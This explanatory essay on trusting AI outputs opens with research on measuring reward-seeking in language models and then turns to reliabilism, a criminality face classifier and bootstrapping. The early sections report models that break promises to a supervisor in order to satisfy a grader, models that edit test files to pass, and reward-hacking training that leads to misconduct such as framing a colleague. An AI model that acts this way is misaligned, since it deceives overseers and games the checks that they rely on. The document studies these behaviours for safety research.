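A reward in training can give a model a habit, such as mentioning goblins, even if the model has no notion of a grader. But a model that has read a great deal about AI training may learn to work out what its grader rewards and produce that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measures how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

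Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model behaves the same way whether it serves the grader or the developers. A similar problem arose with a much simpler program, which was rewarded in a video game for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right, and someone has to move the coin to distinguish it from a program that looks for coins. Højmark and colleagues similarly needed a way to change the grader's preferences.

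Sometimes a model writes that it is serving the grader. A user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should satisfy the grader, and it answered 4. But a model may act on such a belief without writing it down, and its written account of how it reached an answer can be false, as it was when a model explained how it had added 36 and 59.

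### Two copies with opposite beliefs

If researchers state the grader's preference in the prompt, a capable model may suspect a test and do what it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's weights, using synthetic document finetuning. They trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbook pages, all written as though a certain claim were true. Most of the claims were about trivial points of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a multi-line for-loop or a one-line comprehension. The documents described what somebody preferred but never showed a model complying, so the model had no examples of compliance to imitate.

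Changing one belief would not show whether a model is serving the grader. A model that starts writing comprehensions after reading that the grader rewards them may instead have inferred that users like them, or the documents may have made comprehensions more likely to come up. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early experiments. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want its code to comply with EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

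The solution was to set the grader against a rival authority. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a style f and the rival prefers the opposite style. A second copy learns the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's own summary of the study, defines the measure as

grader gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, rival prefers the opposite) − rate of f (grader prefers the opposite, rival prefers f).

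A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, one that always follows the rival has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0. Each copy reads about 4,600 documents for each side, so any general increase in comprehensions from the extra training cancels out in the subtraction. The rival was the users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. EU law served as a control because it should matter little to a programmer.

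The grader gap is a difference in rates under intervention, like the one for portable X-ray machines, but here the researchers changed something in the model rather than in its input. For most comparisons they converted each rate p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 percent can't move much closer to that limit.

### The gap grew during training

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) from an o3 training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The results therefore do not describe the o3 that the public used. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three coding styles and two directions. They averaged the gaps over 14 sets of coding tasks, with about 1,800 outputs per gap.

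The average gap between the grader and each of the three parties it was compared with grew from the first checkpoint to the last, with an estimated probability of growth that rounds to 1.000 in each case. But on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 0.171, so that gap more likely shrank. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints followed any authority in the documents more readily, those gaps should have grown too.

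Better use of the documents could also explain the growing gap, since later checkpoints mentioned them more often in their written reasoning. When the researchers counted only outputs whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. But on the ten tasks they had added to their original four, this filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the first checkpoint's outputs. The reasoning also hardly ever mentioned the rival's preference. If the model recalled only the grader's preference, it faced no conflict and may have assumed that users wanted the same thing. However, the checkpoints usually named the rival's preference correctly when asked.

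The researchers then repeated the comparison with honesty in place of coding style. In one test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its task, but a supervisor grants the necessary rights only if the model promises never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

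| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 runs, so chance accounts for only 3 to 6 points either way. That margin doesn't include chance variation in the extra training, because each figure comes from a single trained copy. When the researchers repeated one coding-style setting five times on a smaller model, the results stayed within 6 points of each other. Any two of those repeats shared more than 80 percent of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger, though it would have to be very large to produce a change from 16 to 78. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. All of this evidence comes from one training run, and other training runs may give different results.

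The late checkpoint had broken its promise nearly as often before the extra training, so the 9 percent figure is more revealing. That copy kept its promises even though it had learned that OpenAI's leadership preferred finishing the task, and someone who looked only at its behaviour would have called it honest.

### Models with known aims

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, to please the users, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps always favoured the authority that the version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and note that the original model leaned further towards the grader on all four sets. If they are right, a change in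 the gap is more reliable evidence of a model's aims than whether the gap is positive or negative.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two more models, which it had rewarded for passing code tests by any means. Both had learned to edit the test files. On short programming tasks, with about 1,000 outputs from each copy, the mean grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b responded more strongly to the training. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why the model also changed how it built lists.

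### Equal scores from different causes

Suppose two coding assistants pass 95 percent of their tests and write identical code for every task. One writes what the user asked for, and the other writes whatever it expects the tests to check. Then somebody makes a mistake in a test, so that it accepts only 5 where the user's request implies 4. The first assistant writes correct code and fails the test, while the second adds a line that returns 5 for that input and passes.

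This case supports the weak claim that a success rate alone never explains a single output. The two assistants had the same success rate and gave the same answers, so the rate cannot account for the difference between the explanations of their answers.

The assistants' different behavior on faulty tests, however, matters only for prediction. A rate measured on sound tests was a poor guide to faulty ones, and a buyer could fix that by measuring a second rate on faulty tests, without knowing why the assistants differ. The difference in explanation would remain even if no test ever contained a mistake. Every prediction about one assistant's code would then hold for the other's, but only one of them would have written different code if the grader had required it.

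The grader gap is an average over many runs, so it doesn't by itself explain any one broken promise. For the late checkpoint, the excess share is (87 − 9) / 87, or about 90 percent. Under the assumptions used for "goblin" and "gremlin", this is the minimum probability that a given broken promise depended on what the model had learned about the two authorities. For the early checkpoint, the minimum is 40 percent. "It broke its promise because of what it thought the grader wanted" is therefore a well-supported explanation of a late checkpoint's output, but a much less secure one for an early checkpoint's. Even the late figure covers the model's beliefs about the grader and the leadership together, because the researchers reversed both preferences at once.

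### Was that the reason it acted on?

Explaining an output by what the model believed about its grader is like explaining a person's action by their reasons. In the early 1960s, many philosophers denied that explanations of actions by reasons cite causes. *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, a 1963 essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), did much to change their minds.

For Davidson, a reason combines a favourable attitude towards some kind of action with a belief that this action is of that kind. Someone flips a switch because they want to turn on the light and believe that the switch will do it. A. I. Melden, one of Davidson's opponents, held that a reason explains an action by showing what the action was. When a driver raises an arm, for example, knowing the intention lets us see the movement as a signal. Davidson accepted this but argued that it was incomplete,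 because the driver may have had a reason to signal and yet have raised the arm for some other reason, perhaps to wave to a friend. Similarly, "he exercised and he wanted to lose weight" can be true when "he exercised because he wanted to lose weight" is false. Davidson proposed that the "because" statement is true only if the reason caused the action, and argued that nobody had offered a satisfactory alternative.

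A model that keeps its promise in an ordinary test may be in the driver's position. Its developers want honesty and its grader rewards honesty, so either could explain what it did. To find out which one it acted on, we need a situation where they conflict, and the documents provide one. Asking the model might not help. In one of Davidson's examples, a person who poisons Charles wants both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive led to the act.

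The late checkpoint kept its promise in 13 percent of runs even when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task. For Davidson, the belief could still be a cause in the other 87 percent. We can know that a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. A belief can also be a cause even though it is a lasting state and not an event. A structural defect can cause a bridge to collapse, provided that some event sets off the collapse. For a model, the arrival of the prompt can be the triggering event.

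*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* objects that Davidson's argument depends on cases where someone acts on one reason rather than another. The essay's opponents can explain these cases by saying that one reason motivated the person more strongly, as those who think reasons are causes must also say. But Højmark and colleagues measured how strongly each authority's preference influenced the model by changing what the model had learned and seeing how its behaviour changed. Anyone who accepts this as a measure of strength accepts a causal measure, at least by Woodward's standard.

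Davidson did not think causation was enough to make something the agent's reason. Thousands of pages praising comprehensions might cause a model to write them without giving it any aim of pleasing the grader. The two-copy design makes this less likely, since both copies read praise of both styles, but it cannot show that the model has an aim in the sense that a person has one.

### Whether the model believes it

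The word "belief" may be too strong. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then defended this view under direct questioning and in debate, and approved of its own cheating. They then rewarded it for cheating on coding problems. Such training tends to make models behave badly in other ways, such as framing a colleague for misconduct. A prompt that called the cheating acceptable during training prevented this. The documents had much the same message but did not prevent it. Models trained on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, while cheating models that had not been trained on them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

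So the documents had produced something that looked like a belief in conversation but did not affect later learning as the prompt did. Jose and Stastny had more success with documents that created a new association than with ones that had to override an old one. The coding-style results are more reliable in this respect, because a model is unlikely to have strong prior beliefs about which quotation marks its grader prefers. In the honesty test, one copy had to learn that OpenAI's leadership prefers finishing a task to honesty, which may contradict much of what it had read before.

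A more cautious explanation is that information about the grader, stored in the weights, made the model more likely to break its promise. This is still causal, but it gives less reason to expect the model to act on that information in other settings, as a person who held the belief would.

### Whether it is still the same model

The extra training is also a problem because the resulting copies differ from the model that the researchers wanted to explain. The three versions of gpt-oss-120b with known aims sided with the right authority in 67 to 72 percent of a separate set of conflicts before the training, but in only 37 to 46 percent afterwards, though still more often than with any other authority. At the early o3 checkpoint, both sets of honesty documents made broken promises much rarer, perhaps because both kept bringing up honesty. Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's removes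 effects that the two share, but not a greater sensitivity to graders that the documents themselves might have created. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the original and retrained models broadly on unrelated tasks.

Comparing checkpoints avoids part of this problem, because all of them received the same documents. The trend would be misleading only if the documents affected later checkpoints differently for some reason other than reward-seeking.

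Højmark and colleagues also stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, without changing the weights. Both the early and the late checkpoint leaned towards the grader, but the late one leaned no further, and in many comparisons it leaned less. The researchers suggest that the late checkpoint reasoned more about being in a test and followed instructions in the prompt less well. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers also count the lack of an increase against the prompt method, when that increase is part of what the study set out to establish.

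In a reply to *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the team's forum post about the study, a reader notes that the researchers did not examine the model's internal activity. The reader cites an experiment in which Anthropic did this with one of its own models. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with awareness of a grader, without retraining the model or telling it anything. The model then earned less reward in training environments where graders were easy to exploit. The changes were mostly in habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, so the experiment is better evidence that awareness of a grader affects how a model writes code than that it would lead a model to break a promise.

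## A face classifier with high accuracy: when a track record justifies belief

Someone who asks a coding assistant for a program wants to know whether to believe the code is correct, and may not care whether the assistant serves its users or its grader. A long record of correct code seems a good reason to believe it. People trust their own memories in much the same way, without knowing how the brain stores them.

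In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed this idea into process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. If a driver's eyesight is reliable at 50 metres, the driver is justified in believing what they read on a road sign that far away, even if they have never had an eye test.

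A model that has answered only three questions, all correctly, has a perfect record but may get most of the next hundred wrong. Some reliabilists judge reliability by actual successes, while Durán sides with those who treat it as a tendency, meaning how often a source would be right over an appropriate range of cases. On that view, a success rate is only evidence of reliability.

Durán contrasts two accounts of when someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output:

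- Somebody has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached the output, and the believer has reasons to think that this was the actual path.
- A reliable algorithm produced the output. Such an algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and its makers specified, coded and maintained it using "reliability indicators".

A tool called LIME can be used to justify a model's output by how the model reached it. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME can identify sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Durán thinks it is circular to justify an output by the workings that produced it. He defends computational reliabilism, the view that an output is justified when it comes from a reliable algorithm.

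There are three types of indicator. Technical performance covers accuracy, error rates, tolerance of changed conditions, and the past successes and failures of the methods. Scientific practice covers the expert knowledge, concepts and theories that the makers built into the algorithm. Social indicators are the debates, tests and replications through which a community comes to accept or reject the outputs. Durán holds that good technical performance is necessary but never sufficient, and illustrates this with software that supposedly recognised criminals by their faces.

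### What 0.9540 measures

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, defend this software and reprint the paper that introduced it. They collected ID photos of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, of whom they classed 730 as criminals and 1,126 as non-criminals. They trained several programs to sort the photos and repeatedly tested the best one, a neural network, on photos they had held back from training.

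Durán writes that the network classified about 95 percent of the faces correctly, citing the figure 0.9540. But in the original paper, 0.9540 is the area under the curve (AUC), and the network's accuracy was 89.51 percent.

The AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen criminal's photo gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal's. Suppose two criminals score 0.9 and 0.6, and three non-criminals score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The criminal has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Accuracy, unlike the AUC, depends on the threshold above which a score means "criminal". A threshold of 0.5 gets four of the five faces right, and a threshold of 0.2 gets only three.

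Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. A program that labeled every man in the collection a non-criminal would be right 60.7 percent of the time, but its AUC would be only 0.5.

Durán's mistake does not affect the argument, because 89.51 percent is still a high score. But Wu and Zhang warn against reading too much into it. In their reply to critics, they assume that the network flags 89 percent of criminals and 7 percent of other men, and that 0.36 percent of men are criminals. Among 100,000 men, 360 would then be criminals, and the network would flag about 320 of them. It would also flag about 6,975 of the other 99,640 men. The chance that a flagged man is a criminal is therefore 320 / 7,295, or about 4.4 percent.

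On the same assumptions, the network classifies 93 percent of all the men correctly, because it rightly clears most of them. A reliabilist who looked only at this overall rate would have to say that a police officer is justified in believing whatever the network outputs, including its accusations, 19 out of 20 of which are false.

### A score that came from the photographs

A more basic problem is that the criminals' and non-criminals' photos came from different sources. According to Wu and Zhang, the criminals' photos were government-issued ID portraits supplied or published by the police, whereas organisations such as estate agents and law firms had taken most of the others for their websites. Bowyer, King and colleagues point out in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (2020) that any consistent difference between the two sources would match the labels perfectly. A network could then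 score well by recognising the source.

Bowyer and colleagues found the same fault in another team's classifier, which had a reported accuracy of 97 percent. All of its criminal photos were printed mugshots digitised with one model of camera, while the non-criminal photos were of live people and taken with various cameras.

Wu and Zhang had tried to rule out such explanations. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48 percent, which they took to show that the two groups of faces differ. But random labels also break the link between label and source, so this test can't distinguish a difference in faces from a difference in photography. They also added visible noise to the photos to mask any trace of the camera, and the network's accuracy fell to 76.88 percent. That is still well above 60.7 percent, but such noise does not hide a facial expression. The angle between the tip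 of the nose and the corners of the mouth, one of the features that separated the groups, was wider for non-criminals. Smiling widens it, and people are more likely to smile for an estate agent's website than for a government ID. Wu and Zhang reply that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only somewhat more relaxed faces. They concede that they did not control for such faint differences in expression, or for social class.

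Bowyer and colleagues go further and argue that no such classifier could work. They imagine five photos of one person, taken before the person thinks of committing a crime, after deciding to commit it, after committing it, in prison and after release. Anyone who labels only some of the photos "criminal" must think that a decision, an act or a conviction visibly changes a face, while anyone who labels all five that way must believe that some people are born criminals.

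This rules out the idea that a face reveals crime as such, but a correlation could have other causes. Poverty might affect both a man's appearance and his chance of arrest, or judges might convict men who look threatening. The stronger objection is therefore that the photos came from different sources, because this undermines the accuracy score itself.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain when a test score carries over to new cases. The test cases must be a random sample from the same population as the new ones, and nobody may have used them to choose the model. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that the score is far from the true rate. With 1,000 test cases, the chance that it is off by 5 percentage points or more is at most 2e⁻⁵, or about 1.3 percent. Wu and Zhang's score does not meet the first condition, because new cases would not be divided,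 as theirs were, into police photos of the guilty and website photos of the innocent.

### Do the indicators rescue reliabilism?

Durán mentions the choice of photos only in passing. The chapter's main objection is that the network is not connected to established knowledge about crime. What counts as criminal depends on laws and social conditions, but the makers built none of this into the program, which only measures faces. Durán calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis" and compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move.

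The comparison with Ptolemy could equally support a reliabilist. A medieval astronomer who used Ptolemy's tables to predict where Mars would appear next month was usually about right, and seems to have been justified in believing the prediction. The mistake was to infer from the predictions that Mars orbits the Earth.

Suppose the face classifier had correctly classified thousands of new men, all photographed with the same camera and in the same clothes, and that nearly all the men it labeled criminals were criminals. Under Goldman's theory, belief in its outputs would be justified, even though the classifier would still have no connection with criminology. If Durán would still deny that the belief was justified, then the requirement of scientific knowledge has nothing to do with how often the outputs are true, and the subject has changed from reliability to agreement with accepted science.

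The indicators help reliabilism more if they are evidence of reliability. Someone who knew some criminology would have doubted from the start that faces reveal crime, and would have looked for another source of the high score. On this reading, the case shows that an unreliable process can produce a high test score, not that a reliable process can fail to justify belief.

Durán's example of a model that predicted pneumonia risk shows what expert knowledge can add. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This was statistically accurate, but doctors had assumed that the model compared patients who received the same care, when care varied with a patient's history. A doctor who sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores could have removed the care that kept those scores low. The model's success rate applied to predictions of how patients fare under their usual care, but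 the doctors were forming beliefs about how patients would fare if they all received the same care.

Grote and colleagues worry that computational reliabilism presupposes what it should provide. Two of its safeguards, expert trust and a history of successful use, work only in a field with settled standards for using such models, and new models tend to unsettle those standards. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, see the theory as a hybrid, in which the reliability of a process justifies a belief even if nobody knows the process is reliable, but a responsible person also needs reasons to think it is. That reading fits the theory's indicators well, because most of them are reasons of that kind.

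### Which cases should the rate cover?

Imagine a chatbot that correctly answers 95 percent of 10,000 test questions about medicines, but only 60 percent of the 500 that are about doses for children. A parent asks it how much of a medicine to give a four-year-old, and believes the answer. It isn't obvious whether the parent's belief comes from a process that is right 95 percent of the time or one that is right 60 percent.

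Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Using the narrowest class doesn't solve it, because that class contains only this question on this occasion. Its accuracy rate is either 0 or 100 percent, so every true belief would be justified and every false one unjustified.

Measuring reliability over all possible inputs, the other extreme, would make almost every AI system unreliable. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, cites an image classifier that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97 percent of possible poses wrong, and took an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Yet similar systems do well on motorways, where buses are usually upright. Buijsman argues that defining the process more narrowly doesn't help much either. Most accounts define the process by the believer's evidence or by how people would ordinarily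 describe it. For the parent, both amount to "the chatbot said so", whether the question is about a child or an adult.

Buijsman proposes keeping the broad process but measuring its reliability over a limited range of inputs. That range depends on the content of the belief and on how similar other inputs are to the actual one. This works well for the face classifier, because we then judge the belief that a man is a criminal by the 4.4 percent rate for accusations rather than the 93 percent rate for all verdicts. Likewise, we judge the parent's belief by the rate for children's doses.

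But similarity is hard to define for a neural network. Buijsman notes that changing a single pixel can completely change a classifier's answer, so two pictures that look identical to a person may differ in ways that affect the answer. Testers can look for the relevant differences by dividing the questions into groups until further division doesn't change the success rate, as Salmon did with statistically relevant factors. They soon run out of data, though. If only three of the 10,000 questions concern four-year-olds with kidney disease, the success rate for that group means very little. Knowing what the model responds to, such as whether it uses the child's weight, would help testers decide which questions to group together.

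If the parent knows only the 95 percent figure, it is reasonable for them to give the answer some weight. A reliabilist would still say the belief is poorly justified, because the process is unreliable for questions like this one, whatever the parent thinks. Once the parent learns of the 60 percent figure, the belief is poorly justified by either standard.

### Rare but serious errors

If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose once in 10,000 answers and is otherwise correct, its success rate is 99.99 percent. Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that reliabilists cannot just count such errors. If an error is bad enough, people should stop treating the algorithm as a source of knowledge, even though its success rate has hardly changed.

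Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts that this is a real challenge and replies with four conditions for keeping, suspending or revising trust after a serious error:

- Run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic. If it was a random fault, it was bad luck, and the algorithm still counts as reliable.
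- If circumstances have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, suspend trust until the old conditions return or the developers adapt the system.
- If a better reliability indicator is available, and using it would remove the grounds for believing the output, adopt it.
- If the makers overlooked something altogether, let the relevant community examine the output and overrule the earlier assessment. A system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman as misusing drugs because her pets' prescriptions were in her name.

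Rerunning a generative model is a weak test of whether a fault is systematic, because the model samples its outputs. Suppose a question has a 2 percent chance of producing a fatal recommendation each time someone asks it. This fault is systematic, since it comes from the weights, but a tester would need about 149 reruns to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it again. A few safe answers would wrongly suggest that the original failure was bad luck.

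Durán's other conditions are more useful, but they mostly deal with errors that someone has already noticed, and the parent has to decide before giving the medicine. Schmidt and Blatt propose a rule that applies in advance: the success rate needed for justification rises with the stakes. They borrow a well-known example in which someone remembers that a bank opens on Saturdays and puts off a deposit until then. Most people would say that this person knows the bank will be open if being wrong would mean a small fine, but many would say that the person doesn't know and ought to check if it would mean disaster. Other philosophers reply that the stakes affect only what the person should do, not whether the person has knowledge or justification, but on either view the parent should check the dose.

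Humphreys also meant that a serious error can cast doubt on whether a source knows what it is talking about. If a doctor looks for the liver in a patient's leg even once, that suggests the doctor's earlier successes were not due to medical knowledge. This inference is less secure for AI systems, which can make bizarre mistakes in unusual cases and still be dependable in ordinary ones, as the overturned bus shows. So a serious error is a reason to find out what kind of case it belongs to. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself after launch because navigation software from the Ariane 4 could not store the new rocket's higher horizontal velocity. Durán treats this as a rare error in a reliable system. It seems more accurate to say that software that was reliable on the Ariane 4 was unreliable on the Ariane 5.

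### The Blue Bus

One night a bus forces a driver off the road. The driver cannot see its colour, but the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the buses in town. Most people think a court should not hold the company liable on this evidence alone, and in 1945 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a similar claim. Suppose instead that half the town's buses are blue and half are red, and a witness who is right about colours 80 percent of the time says the bus was blue. The probability that the bus was blue is again 80 percent, but a verdict against the company seems much more acceptable.

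In 1986 Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed a version with taxis and argued that the market share is not individualised evidence, because such evidence must have an appropriate causal connection with the fact in question. The witness said "blue" because the bus was blue, whereas the company's market share would have been 80 percent whichever bus was on the road. A court that relied on the market share would reach the right verdict only by luck.

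Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, later objected that all evidence is statistical, since a court trusts a witness only because witnesses of that kind are usually right. This is true, but the witness's 80 percent measures how often the testimony matches the colour of the bus, and the market share involves no such match. In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher replaced causation with a counterfactual. If the bus had not been blue, the witness would probably not have said that it was, but the market share would have been the same. The philosopher Martin Smith looks instead at what would need explaining if the evidence were misleading. A witness's mistake would need an explanation, such as bad light, but the presence of one of the other 20 percent of buses would not.

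Thomson's argument was about legal liability, and it may not apply to ordinary belief. Someone who has to bet on the colour of the bus should bet on blue. But it does reveal a gap in what a success rate tells us. Suppose 95 percent of the patients at a clinic have a cold and the rest have something worse. One model writes "cold" for everybody, so it is right 95 percent of the time. A second model is right about 95 percent of the patients with colds and 95 percent of the others, so it has the same success rate. When the first model writes "cold", the probability of a cold stays at 95 percent, where it was before anyone ran the model. When the second writes "cold", the probability rises to

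(0.95 × 0.95) / (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 99.7 percent.

Only the second model's output is evidence about the individual patient. A defender of track records can point out that we can learn this from a more detailed record, because the first model is right about every cold and wrong about everything else. So at this clinic, nobody has to know how either model works to see the difference between them.

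The face classifier is a harder case, and it shows why Thomson needed the word "appropriate". Within Wu and Zhang's collection, its verdicts probably were causally connected to the men's records. Being wanted by the police led to a police photo, whose look led to the label "criminal". If a man had not been wanted, his photo would have come from a website and the label would probably have been different. The verdict therefore passes the counterfactual test inside the collection, but the connection disappears once all the photos come from one source. Nobody could have discovered this from even a detailed track record compiled from the same photos without also knowing where the photos came from or what the network was responding to.

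A chatbot's answer "Canberra" is closer to the witness's testimony than to the market share, because the facts about Australia influenced what people wrote, and their writing influenced the weights. The success rate then indicates how reliably this process leads from the facts to a correct answer.

### Hallucinations, confidence scores and users

Generative models produce long, detailed outputs, which can be wrong in many more ways than a label can. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, argues that past success alone is therefore a precarious basis for trusting them, especially on new kinds of problem. Rathkopf worries most about "corrosive hallucinations", which are errors that change what scientists conclude, do not come from a deliberate simplification, and occur under conditions that nobody knows how to identify. Errors that scientists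 can anticipate are much less harmful, because scientists can avoid relying on the model where such errors are likely.

AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, sometimes produces a plausible structure for a part of a protein that has no fixed shape. It also gives each part a confidence score, which it learned to compute by training on structures that experiments had confirmed. Biologists know not to rely on the parts with low scores. GenCast, a weather model, produces many forecasts from different random draws, and the spread among them indicates how wrong their average is likely to be. If the forecasts for Tuesday's temperature typically differ from their average by 2 degrees, that average should typically be wrong by about 2 degrees. In tests, the ratio of spread to error stayed close to 1.

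Rathkopf presents these methods as an alternative to trusting a track record alone, and also stresses the scientific theory behind the training data. But the confidence scores need a track record too. Biologists rely on them because predictions with high scores have usually agreed with later experiments. The scores are more informative than a single success rate because they sort the outputs into classes with different success rates, which also partly solves the generality problem.

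Rathkopf leaves open whether general-purpose models can become reliable in the same way. A user could copy GenCast's method by asking a chatbot the same question twenty times. Twenty different answers would be a clear warning, but identical answers would be less reassuring, since a mistake learned in training would appear in all of them.

Schmidt and Blatt add that the user is part of the process that has to be reliable. In their example, a police officer uses a robot to map radiation in a suspected bomb laboratory. The map works for radiation from solid objects, so it may mislead an officer who doesn't know that a contaminated room is different. Suppose 90 of the map's 100 readings are correct. An officer who believes them all is right 90 percent of the time. A trained officer who recognises and ignores eight of the ten bad readings forms 92 beliefs, of which 90 are true, or about 98 percent.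 The same machine is part of two processes with different success rates, and testing the machine alone would give only the first officer's rate.

Most users cannot carry out such assessments themselves. Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do so, with access to what they call a construction model, which describes the system's main parts, the design choices behind it and the problems its developers expect. They accept that this brings back some of the transparency that computational reliabilism was meant to do without. Certifiers need to know roughly how a system works to anticipate where it might fail, and so which success rates to measure. A certificate for the medicines chatbot would be of little use to the parent if it gave only the 95 percent figure.

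## Checking a source against itself: the fuel gauge and the self-grading model

The medicines chatbot's score of 95 percent is meaningful only because whoever marked the test knew the right answers. A language model can mark in minutes thousands of answers that would take people much longer, so developers often have models grade answers, sometimes including answers the same model wrote. In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel used the example of a fuel gauge to raise the problem of checking a source against itself, as part of an argument against reliabilism.

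### Roxanne's gauge

Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works, but she has never checked it and has no evidence about whether it works. She can't see into the tank or remember when she last filled it. One morning she looks at the gauge and starts to reason:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full.
4. So the gauge was right today.
5. On each of the next nine days, she goes through the same steps with the new reading and concludes that the gauge was right again.
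6. So the gauge is reliable.

Vogel called this bootstrapping. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, reports wide agreement that something is wrong with it, but not on what the problem is.

Reliabilism seems to allow every step. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". The gauge is also reliable, so she is justified in believing that the tank is full, even though she doesn't know this about the gauge. The remaining steps are inferences from these beliefs. Brueckner and Buford (2009), in *Bootstrapping and knowledge of reliability*, mention Goldman's standard for inferences, conditional reliability, which requires that true premises usually lead to true conclusions. Deduction always meets this standard, and induction from many cases usually does.

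Blaming the induction in step 6 would not help much. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum supposes that Roxanne already knows the gauge is either always right or always wrong, so after a single reading she can deduce that it is reliable. Many reliabilists add that evidence against a source can remove the justification for trusting it, but Roxanne has no such evidence. She only lacks evidence in the gauge's favour, and Titelbaum argues that counting this against her would go against the spirit of reliabilism.

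A reliabilist could reply that the six steps together form a single process, which is unreliable because it approves every gauge. If half of all gauges are broken, it is right half the time. But this reply faces the generality problem, because reliabilism doesn't settle whether to judge the process over all gauges, where it does badly, or over the readings of this particular gauge, where every step leads to the truth.

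### Cohen's principle and the regress

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises for any theory, including reliabilism, on which people can learn from a source before they know it is reliable. He called it the problem of easy knowledge, because such theories make it too easy to find out that a source is reliable. Melchior's *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism* sets out the principle that would prevent this, which Cohen labelled KR: nobody gains knowledge from a source without knowing that it is reliable.

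KR stops Roxanne at step 2, but it also threatens a regress. She could check the gauge with a dipstick, but she would first have to know that the dipstick is reliable, perhaps by testing it with measured amounts of fuel. For that, she would need to know that her measuring jug and her eyesight are reliable, and she can't test her eyesight without using her eyes or some other sense. The checks either go on forever, return to a source she has already used, or end with a source she trusts without knowing it to be reliable, which KR forbids.

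Melchior concludes that we have only three options, all unattractive: accept easy knowledge, accept that we know almost nothing, or deny that people know the obvious consequences of what they know. For an example of the third, suppose a tenant reads a thermometer and learns that the temperature is 73 degrees. It follows that the landlord has not rigged the thermometer to show 73 when the temperature is something else. If we say that the tenant knows the temperature but can't use this inference to rule out the trick, we have to accept that the tenant may know the temperature without knowing that the the thermometer isn't rigged in this way. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism, which would make easy knowledge the lesser evil.

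Crispin Wright proposed a compromise in 2004. He thinks people are entitled to accept, without evidence, that their most basic ways of finding things out, such as perception, are reliable. A fuel gauge is not one of these, and presumably a language model is not either. So if Wright is correct, we can demand evidence that a chatbot is reliable without first proving that our eyes are.

### A test that the gauge could not fail

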